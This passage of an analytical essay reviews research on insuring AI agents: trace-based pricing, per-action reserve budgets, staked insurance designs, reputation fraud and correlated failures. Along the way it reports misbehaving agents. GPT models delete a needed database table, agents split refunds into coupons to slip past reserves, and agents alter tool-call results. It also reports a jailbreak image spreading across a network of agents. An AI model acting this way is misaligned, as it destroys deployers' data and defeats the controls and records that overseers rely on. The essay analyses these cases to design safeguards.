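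Hardly any company would pay over $12,000 to insure a $29,200 risk when, by the study's assumptions, an engineer could review the task for $80. For a task like this, the calculation is useful as a warning before the ninth step.

### Accurate prices and unchanged losses

The researchers tested their method on a synthetic portfolio, with five runs of 5,000 simulated tasks. The customers ranged from users with read-only agents and about $2,000 of exposed assets to finance departments with about $250,000. A flat price for everyone missed a task's true expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for a price based on the trace.

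The study then applied the same rules to 1,000 real coding-agent traces from the SWE-smith collection and compared several ways of pricing and controlling the work. The $11,000 in the table follows from the 72% fall in tail losses that the study reports for its own control method.

| Policy | Share of tasks interrupted | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flat price | None | About $11,000 |
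| Price based on the trace | None | About $11,000 |
| Interrupt every deletion, database change or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Interrupt when the expected saving exceeds the cost of review | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

More accurate prices did not change the tail losses. According to the study, this is because a premium moves a loss from one party to another, while a review can prevent it. The study's own method matched the AI panel's protection with just over a third as many interruptions, because it did not interrupt risky-looking steps when little money was at stake.

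This result is important, but the design of the experiment guarantees half of it. The simulated customers cannot respond to a price by buying a safeguard, using the agent less or switching to a safer one, so the experiment could not have found that premiums change behaviour. It does show that an accurate premium achieves nothing by itself if nobody acts on it. The benefit of interruptions also depends on an assumption about what share of the loss a review will prevent, and tired employees who approve whatever they see would prevent less.

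### How much of the accuracy is built in

Pricing error fell from $17,700 to $569 largely because the pricing method recovers numbers that the researchers' program put into the simulated data. For each task, the program draws a true chance of failure, then creates the agent's steps by adding a little random noise to that number. The pricing method reads the steps, recovers the number almost intact, and combines it with the task's assumed severity. The program calculates the "true" loss by multiplying the original number by the same severity.

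The study is correct that nothing leaks, because the price never depends on whether the task actually failed. But this doesn't address the separate problem that real agents' logs don't contain a slightly noisy copy of their failure rate.

The subsidy of $17,000 to $20,000 that safer customers pay under a flat price comes even more directly from the assumptions. The study assigns financial tasks a 15% chance of a $501,000 loss, so their expected loss is about $75,000. The same calculation gives about $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work, and $300 for documents. The average of the four is about $19,900. Charging everyone that amount overcharges the three safer groups by the reported amounts and undercharges financial tasks by $55,000. An insurer doesn't need a trace to find this subsidy, and could remove most of it by asking what job the agent does.

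The real traces do not solve the problem, because they include no record of money lost. The researchers assigned losses using their own scoring rules, then checked how well prices based on the same rules matched those losses. In one test, they left out one type of customer when setting prices, then applied the prices to that type. The pricing error was 69% to 99.6% lower than with a flat price. This suggests that the rules apply consistently to new customers, but it cannot show that the rules are right.

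A fairer test is whether the risk scores predict something that the rules did not create, such as whether a task actually succeeded. Across 5,000 coding traces, the score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same logs reached 68%. In customer-service tasks the relationship could reverse, since some agents failed because company policy stopped them from acting. The traces seem to contain some information about risk, but much less than the pricing results imply.

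An expert also checked 300 of the study's labels and left 295 unchanged. The expert was reviewing suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely, and the researchers accept that the check does not confirm the dollar amounts. They describe their results as evidence about which policies work better than others, not as final rates. Whatever the study's limits, it is mathematically true that if customers with the same product have different expected losses, information that separates them allows a more accurate price. Insurers will not know how much more accurate until they have real claims to compare.

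### The cost of staying solvent

Better information about each task did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of simulated periods, compared with 1.7% under a rival formula that undercharged for tail risk. With λ at 1, the figures were 79.8% and 4.5%. The simulation gave the insurer no capital of its own and no reinsurance, so these figures do not forecast how often a real insurer would fail.

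The higher charge drives customers away. As λ rose from 0.3 to 1, the share of simulated tasks worth insuring fell from 78.7% to 51.5%. Choosing the best control for each task brought the share back up to 67.5%, because a task with a smaller worst case needs less capital. The insurer therefore has a commercial reason to demand precautions, which can make an unaffordable policy cheap enough to sell.

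Capping the premium is another way to keep coverage affordable, but it weakens the incentive to reduce risk. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* limits premiums in its simulation to 18% of a firm's assets. A firm at the cap pays nothing more if its agent becomes riskier, and it gets no discount for a safeguard unless the safeguard brings its premium below the cap.

### Why the agent's role may have to be narrow

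*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* limits its method to agents with a fixed role partly for a statistical reason. To price from traces, an insurer has to learn from past tasks how each feature of a trace affects losses. The number of past tasks it needs grows roughly in line with

B⁴ × R⁴ × d ÷ Δ²

where B is the largest possible loss, R limits the size of the features, d is the number of features, and Δ is the improvement in accuracy that the traces could offer. Doubling the number of features doubles the history required, and halving the possible improvement quadruples it. A refund agent with three tools and a limit on its number of steps keeps d small. An agent that may use any tool for any purpose has no natural limit on d.

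The theorem shows when pricing from traces will work, but not that it must fail in other cases. The study concedes that software could compress a general-purpose agent's behaviour into a few features, but argues that a contract priced on those features would be impossible to administer, because neither the customer nor the claims adjuster could tell which activities the premium covered. This is the more convincing part of the argument. Still, an insurer could cover a general-purpose agent with a strict spending cap and a low policy limit, which would limit the loss without restricting what the agent does. The price would then depend more on the cap than on the agent's behaviour.

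Even if an agent's role is narrow, its history may not predict its future performance. The theorem assumes that past tasks are independent of one another and resemble future ones. A new version of the underlying model can also make the history out of date, even if the agent's job stays the same.

### Pricing each action in advance

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, goes further and proposes pricing individual actions before they happen. The shop's refund agent would have no direct access to the payment system and could only propose refunds. Separate software would sort each proposal into one of seven classes, each with a fixed response. Small refunds would go straight through. A large refund would have a safe alternative, such as a draft for an employee to approve. The software would estimate how much more the refund could cost than the draft, add a margin for error, and set that amount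 aside from a fixed budget. If too little of the budget remained, the software would send the employee the draft instead of issuing the refund.

Chen tried this in a simple simulation of customer service, with five scenarios and losses that included wrongly refusing an honest customer. Without controls, the average loss was $302. With a budget of 400 units, the agent could use 63% of its authority, weighted by how consequential each action was, and the average loss fell to $52. With 700 units, it could use 77%, and the loss was $147. With 1,000, the agent could do everything, and the loss was $302 again. An insurer could charge more for a larger budget, and the shop would then have to decide how much freedom for its agent was worth paying for.

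The method is also supposed to guarantee that total losses stay within the reserves with a chosen probability. If the shop wants 95% confidence over 100 actions and spreads the risk evenly, each action's reserve has to cover its loss 99.95% of the time. Estimating such a reserve takes a lot of data about rare losses, which insurers lack. Chen has not yet tested the reserves on new data.

A live test used three models on two database tasks, with five repetitions of each. A budget of 500 units prevented every loss in all 30 trials, but it did so by ruling out the most damaging action, which needed a reserve of about 6,400. When Chen raised the budget to 6,500, each GPT model deleted a table that the company still needed in all five of its trials, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two. Deployers with identical budgets could therefore present different risks, so an insurer would still want to know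 which model each one used.

An annual premium works only if the deployer responds to it, whereas a budget stops the agent even if nobody is paying attention. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) presents pricing by action as a replacement for annual liability coverage, but setting aside a reserve does not compensate anybody, so somebody still has to pay when a loss occurs. The system also does not protect against a thief who steals the payment system's credentials and bypasses it.

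An agent, or a customer who manipulates one, may also look for actions that need no reserve. In an early version, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons for the same customer needed no reserve, so $500 went out anyway. Chen closed the gap by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and setting the reserve at 1.5 times the total above $50. The ten coupons then needed 1.5 × $450 = 675 units, and the software checked the whole bundle before releasing any of it. The fix depends on recognising the customer, so a fraudster with ten accounts might still collect ten coupons.

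## Can insurance help agents trust agents they do not know?

A shop can test its own agent and cap its spending, but it has no such control over the agents its agent deals with. Suppose the refund agent receives a large batch of disputed claims and pays an outside agent $5,000 to check them for fraud. The refund agent cannot tell whether the outside agent is good at spotting fraud, will do the work it charges for, or still runs on the model that produced its good results last month. If the outside agent does the job badly, the shop will pay out $10,000 in fraudulent refunds.

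*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports an experiment with four AI sellers and four AI buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer had a small problem or a big one, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment fixed small problems and an expensive one fixed both, so a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. When the agents met only once, buyers stayed out of the market unless the sellers had instructions to maximise the joint payoff. When a rule required sellers to fix the problem, every buyer entered, but sellers with no instructions to consider the buyer still overcharged.

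Sellers in the experiment could not break that rule, so the result shows the most a guarantee could achieve. Insurance is weaker because it only promises to pay if the seller fails and the buyer can prove it.

### Why a good record is not enough

Buyers usually deal with strangers by looking at their record. Erlei and Meub let some buyers recognise individual sellers over 16 rounds. This raised the market's total income from $234 to $322 when sellers had no particular goal, but cut buyers' income from $160 to $55 when sellers were instructed to maximise their own payoff. Those buyers would have earned $102 by staying out of the market, but they kept returning to sellers that cheated them as long as prices were low.

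In an open network, an agent's record may be false. ERC-8004 is a set of public registers for AI agents, kept on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single organisation controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the 173,473 agents registered on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Anyone can rate an agent without having bought anything, except its registered owner or operator, and an owner can get around this rule by opening a new account. On Base, one of the three blockchains, a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent, and one top rating could lift the median agent's score to 90 out of 100.

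The researchers flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably coordinated because their accounts were funded from a common source. Some of these reviewers may be genuine, since a company can fund accounts for many real customers. But without the flagged reviewers, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a real payment and using a median, so that one extreme score cannot move the result. But even honest ratings can mislead. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs.

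A record also covers only past behavior, and an operator can replace an agent's model overnight. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises one model and serves a smaller one from the same family. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Unofficial resellers are probably worse than the market as a whole, but even a service that passes such a check may switch models afterward.

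The checks can also wrongly flag honest sellers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, found that three of six existing methods rejected every honest service that had only switched off the model's reasoning mode. Their method starts with a list of permitted settings and rejects the seller's claim only if none of those settings explains all the evidence. It kept false flags within the intended limit in every experiment and separated substitutes from honest services almost perfectly. An insurer could write such a list into its policy and run the test regularly.

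Proof of coverage would add to these records by showing the refund agent that someone had agreed to pay if the fraud checker failed, regardless of how reliable its ratings were. An honest new agent could offer this assurance on its first day. An insurer can also demand inspections that a one-time customer cannot, because an agent that refuses will not get coverage.

### The Insured Agents design

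*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes a way to supply such proof. The design has four roles, which either software or institutions can fill. A service agent does the work, a user hires it, an insurer covers it, and a verifier settles disputes.

Before the work begins, the insurer examines the service agent and sells it a policy. The insurer then locks up its own money, called a stake, in a register that links the stake to the agent's identity. The agent pays a premium and may deposit a deductible in advance, which the insurer can seize if the agent misbehaves.

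In return for coverage, the agent gives the insurer private access to its records. These might come from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that protects data from the rest of the machine and lets others verify which program is running. The insurer can then investigate a claim without publishing customers' data. Several specialists might share the work. For example, one could test the language model and another could check the agent's spending limits. A master insurer would then rely on their work when it posts the final stake.

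When the refund agent wants to hire the fraud checker, it asks for proof of active coverage. It may insist on a minimum amount or a particular insurer. If the work goes wrong, the shop files a claim with evidence and a small bond, and the insurer either pays or denies the claim. After a denial, the shop can drop the claim or escalate it to the verifier by posting another bond, which the insurer must match. If the verifier rules for the shop, the shop receives compensation from the insurer's stake and possibly from the fraud checker's deductible. If the shop loses, it forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee.

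Hu and Chen have not built their design or tested it in a simulation, and they call it a design pattern rather than a fully specified protocol. According to the survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), most other work on stakes, insurance and reputation for agents also still consists of narrow protocols, proposals and single prototypes.

### The theorem

Hu and Chen support the design with a theorem. It concerns a market in which the agent is honest, the insurer pays valid claims and rejects false ones, and the user escalates only valid claims. No participant can gain by departing from this behaviour alone if three conditions hold:

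- **Access to justice:** 2L + B > F
- **Solvency:** S ≥ L
- **Deterrence:** D + V > G

Here L is the user's loss, B is the bond that each side posts in a dispute, F is the verifier's fee, and S is the insurer's stake. D is the agent's deductible, V is the value of its future business, and G is what it gains by cheating.

Suppose the fraud checker can save $4,000 by secretly using a cheaper model, and the switch would cost the shop $10,000 in fraudulent refunds. The agent's deductible is $1,000 and its future business is worth $5,000. The insurer's stake is $10,000, the bond is $500 and the verifier charges $1,500.

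The proof uses backward induction, working out the last decision first and then what each earlier player would do if it could foresee the later ones. The shop decides last, choosing whether to escalate or drop a valid claim that the insurer has denied. In the proof, escalating is worth L + B − F = $9,000 to the shop and dropping the claim is worth −L = −$10,000, so the shop escalates. It would not escalate a false claim, because it would lose $2,000 in bond and fee.

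When the insurer receives a claim, it foresees whether the shop will dispute a denial. Paying a valid claim costs the insurer $9,000 after it seizes the deductible. Denying the claim and losing the dispute would cost it $12,000 and do some damage to its reputation, so it pays. It rejects false claims because the shop will not pursue them.

The agent moves first and foresees all of this. Cheating would gain it $4,000 but cost it $6,000 through the deductible and lost future business, so it does the work honestly.

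The proof contains an accounting error. The loss has already happened when the shop decides whether to escalate, so it belongs in both branches. If the shop escalates and wins, compensation cancels the loss and the shop is left with B − F. If it drops the claim, it is left with −L. Escalation is therefore better when L + B > F, which is stricter than 2L + B > F.

The difference matters for small claims. With a loss of $1,000, a bond of $200 and a fee of $1,500, the published condition holds because $2,200 exceeds $1,500. But the shop would lose $1,300 if it escalated and $1,000 if it gave up, so the insurer could safely deny the valid claim, and the agent would keep its gain.

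In the proof, the user also pays the verifier's fee even after winning, although the paper's rules make the loser pay. Under those rules, a user who wins recovers the whole loss and gains the insurer's bond. Escalating a valid claim would then always be worthwhile, so the design would not need the first condition.

### What stops an agent from cheating

A more serious weakness of the deterrence condition is that it does not include the insurer's stake. The stake compensates the shop, but an agent that cheats loses only the deductible and its future business.

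If the fraud checker's future business is worth $500 instead of $5,000, cheating still gains it $4,000 but costs it only $1,500, so it cheats and comes out $2,500 ahead. The insurer compensates the shop. Raising the insurer's stake from $10,000 to $1 million would not change the checker's decision.

Hu and Chen expect insurers to vet and monitor agents closely because the insurers' own money is at risk. This is plausible, but the theorem does not show it, since the insurer in their model acts only after a claim. To deter this agent, the insurer would need a deductible above $3,500. New agents have the least future business to lose, so deterring them would take the largest deductibles, although one purpose of the design is to spare agents from posting large sums.

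The threat of losing future business also does little to deter an operator that can cheat, open a new account and buy another policy. Insurance therefore needs stable identities, as reputation does. An insurer is better placed to establish them than a reputation system, because it can ask for the operator's legal name and refuse to insure that operator again. The operator could still buy a policy elsewhere unless other insurers knew about the refusal.

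### Judges, insurers and hardware that can fail

The theorem assumes that the verifier never makes mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Cheng Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated judge that searches an agent's logs for violations of precise rules, such as a ban on paying unapproved recipients. The judge found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. When the researchers changed some of the agents' software to keep better records, the rate rose to 79.8%. The judge raised a false alarm in about 7% of runs without a violation.

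These error rates could change the fraud checker's decision even when its future business is worth $5,000. Being caught costs it $6,000, so cheating is unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. At 63.6%, the expected penalty is $3,816 and the checker cheats, while at 79.8% the penalty rises to $4,788 and it stays honest. A deliberate cheat might be caught less often than this, because it could choose violations that the logs do not record.

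Dishonest users can exploit false alarms. A false claim for $10,000 with a 7.4% chance of winning has an expected payout of $740. The user would have to risk a bond of about $800 to make such claims unprofitable, and a bond that large may also deter honest users with little cash.

Agents may tamper with the evidence too. Cheng Hua's team cites the research organisation METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found agents altering the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. Sealed hardware could make tampering harder, but Hu and Chen concede that it has flaws and can leak information through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. A leak could expose customers' data, and an operator who extracted the hardware's secret keys might forge the records the insurer relies on.

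The solvency condition requires the insurer's stake to cover one user's loss, but the fraud checker may serve many shops at once. If 100 agents could each cause a $10,000 loss, an insurer would have to lock up $1 million to back them all in full, as much as the agents would have to post themselves. It could hold less, such as $100,000, but the guarantee would then depend on few of them failing at the same time.

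The theorem also doesn't cover collusion, because it considers only one participant changing its behaviour at a time. Suppose the shop and the fraud checker stage a $10,000 loss and split the compensation. They lose the $1,000 deductible and, for an agent with few prospects, $500 of future business, which leaves a profit of $8,500 to share. An operator might also collude with its insurer to deny valid claims. Hu and Chen list collusion between insurers and agents as an open problem.

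### Escrow, deposits and identities

Older arrangements can provide some of the same assurance without an insurer. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. The seller can also post its own money as collateral, which the buyer receives if the seller fails to deliver. The table shows both arrangements for the fraud checker with only $500 of future business, on the assumption that the shop always discovers cheating in time and proves it.

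| Arrangement | What the shop recovers | What cheating costs the agent | Does the $4,000 gain make cheating worthwhile? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No protection | Nothing | $500 | Yes |
| Escrow of the $5,000 fee | $5,000 | $5,500 | No |
| Agent's own deposit of $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,500 | No |
| Insurance with a $1,000 deductible | $10,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
| Insurance and escrow | $15,000 | $6,500 | No |

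Escrow deters this agent at little cost, while insurance alone does not. But escrow works only if the shop discovers the bad work before releasing the fee, and it cannot repay the fraudulent refunds. A deposit both deters the agent and compensates the shop, but an agent with 50 such jobs at once would have to lock up $500,000. Insurance is most useful when the possible loss is much larger than the fee and the agent has little capital.

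*Quantifying Trust* (Wenyue Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard that matches the buyer's protection to the job. If the buyer risks only the fee, as when it orders a report, escrow is enough. If the agent must handle the buyer's money before anyone can check the result, the buyer can also purchase coverage from an underwriter, which may require collateral from the agent. In the paper's example, an agent converts $10 into Canadian dollars. Its $2 fee goes into escrow, the underwriter charges the buyer $0.20, and the agent posts $1 as collateral. If the agent refuses to post it, the job goes ahead only when a person explicitly accepts the whole risk.

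The researchers tested the standard only in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. When premiums equalled expected losses, coverage cut users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. Much of that shortfall may be bad luck in one run, since premiums set at that level should break even on average. With premiums 10% higher, the underwriter finished $3,419 ahead. Setting premiums at twice expected losses reduced the share of jobs with coverage from 45% to 13%. Three of the researchers have an interest in the standard's adoption because they work for t54.ai, which publishes its software, or for Virtuals, which has its own system for commerce between agents.

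Researchers have built working prototypes of deposit schemes. Cheng Hua's team built one called "verifiable agent insurance", though it has no insurer. An agent's provider deposits money to back specific promises, and software pays a user who proves that a promise was broken. If the provider does not produce matching logs within three days, the user wins automatically. However, a provider can pose as a user, break a promise to itself, and claim its own deposit before real victims do. If an insurer supplied the money, the provider could use the same trick to steal from the insurer.

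*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares deposits on a blockchain with escrow held by a central platform. In simulated database accidents, each system left 2,470 units of harm uncompensated, compared with 5,000 under only permission checks and attempts to undo the damage. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from letting fewer actions run, and the rest from payouts. Their results matched because both systems used the same payout rule. The choice between them depends on whether the parties trust the platform to hold and release the money. The blockchain version relies on outsiders to challenge inflated claims, and when nobody did, uncompensated losses rose about fivefold.

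Deposits, insurance and ratings all work better when agents have reliable identities, although an identity alone compensates nobody. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, network address, model version, authority to pay, permitted tasks and past behaviour. The refund agent could then at least notice that the fraud checker had changed its declared model since its last good review.

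### What a buyer learns from proof of coverage

Hu and Chen suggest displaying coverage as a badge. If the refund agent can verify the badge, it can confirm that a particular insurer has accepted some of the fraud checker's risk and that the policy is active. If the insurer has locked up a stake, the refund agent can also check that the money exists. A verifiable badge gives the refund agent more information than anonymous ratings would, and is more expensive for a dishonest operator to fake.

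The badge does not show that the fraud checker is good at its job. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss and another has a 15% chance. An insurer might cover the first for a little over $100 and the second for a little over $1,500, and both would display the same badge. A buyer could tell them apart if the badge showed the premium, but an insurer trying to win customers might charge a risky agent too little.

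The fraud checker's policy may also exclude the loss that the shop fears most. If the policy covers only an approved model and the operator secretly switches to a cheaper one, the shop could go uncompensated, unless the insurer has to pay first and recover the money from the operator. The badge would also have to show how much of the policy limit remains, since other customers may already have claimed most of it.

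Coverage does little about harm that nobody notices. In Erlei and Meub's market, once the seller has fixed a buyer's problem, the buyer cannot tell whether it paid for a treatment it did not need. Similarly, if the fraud checker wrongly rejects honest customers' claims, the shop saves money and may never complain. The badge could make such errors more common if the refund agent stops checking work that someone else has insured.

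## What happens when many agents fail together?

The fraud checker's insurer can pay for one bad job, but perhaps not for a hundred in the same week. Agents can fail together because they rely on a supplier that fails, because they have the same weakness, or because one agent's failure sets off others. An insurer needs to know which cause it faces, since a remedy for one may be useless against another. For example, a second model provider protects the shop when the first goes offline, but not when both providers' models accept the same false complaint.

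### A supplier fails

Most agents depend on a handful of companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A fault at one of these companies can affect thousands of deployers that have no dealings with one another. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for instance, came from a single decision by OpenAI.

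The makers of popular agent software are in a similar position. Salesforce's Agentforce, which businesses use to run agents on their customer records, had a flaw that could have let an attacker extract those records. The flaw affected every Agentforce agent, however careful the business using it. A supplier can also cause trouble without making a mistake. If it retires an old model, thousands of businesses may have to move to a replacement at about the same time, which changes all their risks together.

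*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that the danger is limited because model providers run several families of models with different failings, and most developers of agents keep a backup from another provider. But a backup helps mainly when the failure is obvious. Software can switch providers within seconds if a model stops answering, whereas nothing triggers a switch if a model approves too many refunds. Leung and colleagues add that the backup provider has to be able to take over in practice, which a deployer can check by rehearsing the switch. However, one shop's rehearsal does not show what would happen if 1,000 shops switched to the same backup at once.

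### Many agents have the same weakness

Agents may also make the same mistakes independently. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions in a simulated market. They got 67.6% right, no better than the 70.2% that one agent got alone. The agents tended to get the same questions right or wrong.

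In separate runs without a market, the errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent forecasters that ten such agents are worth is

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

A shop that has ten copies of a model vote on each large refund may therefore get little more protection than from one copy.

Using models from different companies may help less than a deployer would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation would appear among any sensible forecasters, because a surprising outcome makes them all wrong in the same direction. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training.

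*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of tests, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company, or with a similar design or size, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

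These studies measured answers to questions, not financial losses, and some of the models they tested are now old. They still give an insurer reason to doubt that customers with different model providers have independent risks. An attacker could also exploit a shared weakness, for example with a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many models, or through a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports only demonstrations of such attacks so far, and attributes the lack of major losses to how quickly developers fix flaws.

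A legal change could also raise claims across an insurer's whole portfolio, even if the agents stayed the same. For example, an appeal court might make deployers liable for a kind of mistake they had not previously had to pay for. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

### One agent sets off another

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment on a simulated network of up to a million agents that could read images. The researchers introduced one image designed to make an agent ignore its safety rules. The harmful instructions spread through the agents' routine exchanges until they compromised the entire network. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would be enough for a million agents and 30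 for a billion.

Other researchers produced a similar effect with text alone, using instructions that each compromised agent forwarded to the next. A third team altered one agent's internal parameters so that it treated a false statement as fact. The falsehood spread through a group chat and persisted because other agents saved it in records they consulted later. A filter for suspicious commands would probably miss this attack, since the messages need not contain any.

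Agents can cause harm together without anyone intending it. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an evil persona and posted the results online. The chatbot found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again. A similar loop could occur among trading agents, where one agent's sale lowers a price, the lower price makes other agents sell, and the price falls further.

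Cutting the connections between agents can stop this kind of failure, unlike one caused by a shared weakness. The two can also occur together, and harmful instructions spread further if most of the agents that receive them have the same flaw.

### Why pooling breaks down

An insurer normally makes uncertain losses manageable by pooling many of them. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Its expected total loss is $10 million a year, whether the losses are independent or a single cause triggers all 1,000 at once. But the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically lies from its expected value, is much larger when the losses happen together.

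For one policy with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $99,500. For 1,000 such policies, the standard deviation of the total loss is √1,000 times that figure if the losses are independent, because higher and lower losses partly cancel out, and 1,000 times that figure if the losses all happen together.

| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
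|---|---:|---:|
| Expected total | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | About $100 million |
| Total in 99 years out of 100, on average | Usually $4 million to $17 million | Nothing |
| Total in the other year | Somewhat more or less | $1 billion |

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a general formula for a shared shock. In a year with probability q, the shock occurs and each policy has an average loss of S. In any other year, each policy has an average loss of I, and those losses are independent. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy (the square of its standard deviation) approaches

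q × (1 − q) × (S − I)².

In the example, q is 0.01, S is $1 million and I is zero. The formula gives a standard deviation of about $99,500 per policy, or $99.5 million for all 1,000. The formula does not include the number of policies, so the insurer cannot reduce this part of the risk by selling more policies.

Total losses vary much more when even a small part of the risk is shared. Suppose nine-tenths of the expected loss comes from independent accidents and one-tenth from a 0.1% chance that every policyholder loses $1 million together. The expected total is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is about $32 million, roughly ten times what it would be if all losses were independent.

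The insurer has to hold capital against such years. If losses are independent, $20 million would cover every claim in more than 99.8% of years, but if they share one cause, the insurer needs $1 billion to be sure of paying. If investors want 8% a year on their capital, that return adds $1,600 to the price of each policy in the first case and $80,000 in the second, on top of an expected loss of $10,000. Few firms would pay $90,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

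Leung and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the failure of a major model provider. Ordinary insurance requires largely independent losses and customers willing to pay the premium, and they argue that such a failure violates both requirements. It is also harder to model than a hurricane, whose damage rises with measurable wind speed. They found no public product that covers the losses one provider's failure would cause across many insurers. Mutual pools and government backstops might supply the missing capital, but they would not make the agents fail less often.

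### Harm to other firms' agents

A premium gives a firm a reason to prevent only the losses that its policy covers. Suppose eleven firms' agents exchange messages. Each year, a given firm has a 10% chance of losing $1 million to a malicious message from outside. Each of the other ten firms also has a 5% chance of losing $1 million because the first firm's agent passes the harm on to it. A filter on outside messages costs the first firm $200,000 a year and prevents both kinds of loss.

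The filter saves the firm's own insurer an expected $100,000 and the other firms' insurers a total of $500,000. Even if the firm's insurer takes the full $100,000 off the premium, the firm would still lose $100,000 by buying the filter, so it doesn't buy one, although the filter would save the group three times what it costs. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

Liability law could make the firm bear the cost. If the ten others could recover their losses from whichever firm passed on the message, installing the filter would lower the firm's liability premium by another $500,000. But they would have to trace the message and show that the sender was at fault, which may be difficult if the message passed through several agents.

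An insurer that covered several of the firms would also have a reason to act. If it covered four, a $200,000 filter at one of them would save it $100,000 on that firm and $150,000 on the other three, so it could pay for the filter itself. If it covered all eleven, the same filter would save it $600,000. The arrangement is fragile, because once all eleven firms have filters and pay for them through their premiums, one firm could gain by moving to a rival insurer and dropping its filter. It would save $200,000, take on an expected loss of $100,000, and still benefit from the other firms' filters.

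### When each firm waits for the others

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines a related problem that arises when a loss can happen only once. Its main example is airline security. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags may still load a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. Because a plane can be destroyed only once, the airline gains less from its own screening when a transferred bag is more likely to contain a bomb.

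The eleven firms would face this problem if the loss were, say, the leak of a trade secret. Suppose the filter now costs only $70,000. If all ten other firms have one, a firm's own filter removes a 10% chance of losing $1 million. That is worth $100,000, so the firm buys it. If none of the others has a filter, there is a 40% chance that the secret leaks through one of them anyway, and the firm's own filter is worth only about $60,000. In general, a firm buys protection if

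cost < p × L × (1 − q)ᵏ,

where p is the chance of a direct loss, L is the size of the loss, q is the chance of receiving the harm from one unprotected partner, and k is the number of unprotected partners. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches zero.

The two stable outcomes are therefore that every firm buys the filter or that none does. If every firm buys it, the cost to each is $70,000 a year. If none does, each has a 46% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of about $460,000, but no firm can improve its position by buying a filter alone.

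A few firms may be able to move the whole group to the better outcome. Heal and Kunreuther, in a general model also titled *Interdependent Security*, call the smallest group that can do this the minimum critical coalition and show that it is also the cheapest. In the example, this coalition has four members. Once four firms have filters, each remaining firm has only six unprotected partners, which makes its own filter worth about $73,500, so it buys one. An insurer that covered only four of the eleven firms could start this process by requiring them to have filters.

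This result is encouraging for insurance, but it depends on the price of protection. The $200,000 filter would never spread this way, because it costs a firm more than the firm's own expected loss even when every other firm has one. Tipping also matters less for refund fraud, which can happen to the same shop repeatedly. A shop's filter then keeps its full value to the shop whatever its partners do, but the shop still doesn't consider the harm to those partners when deciding whether to buy one.

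### Can insurance make a network less secure?

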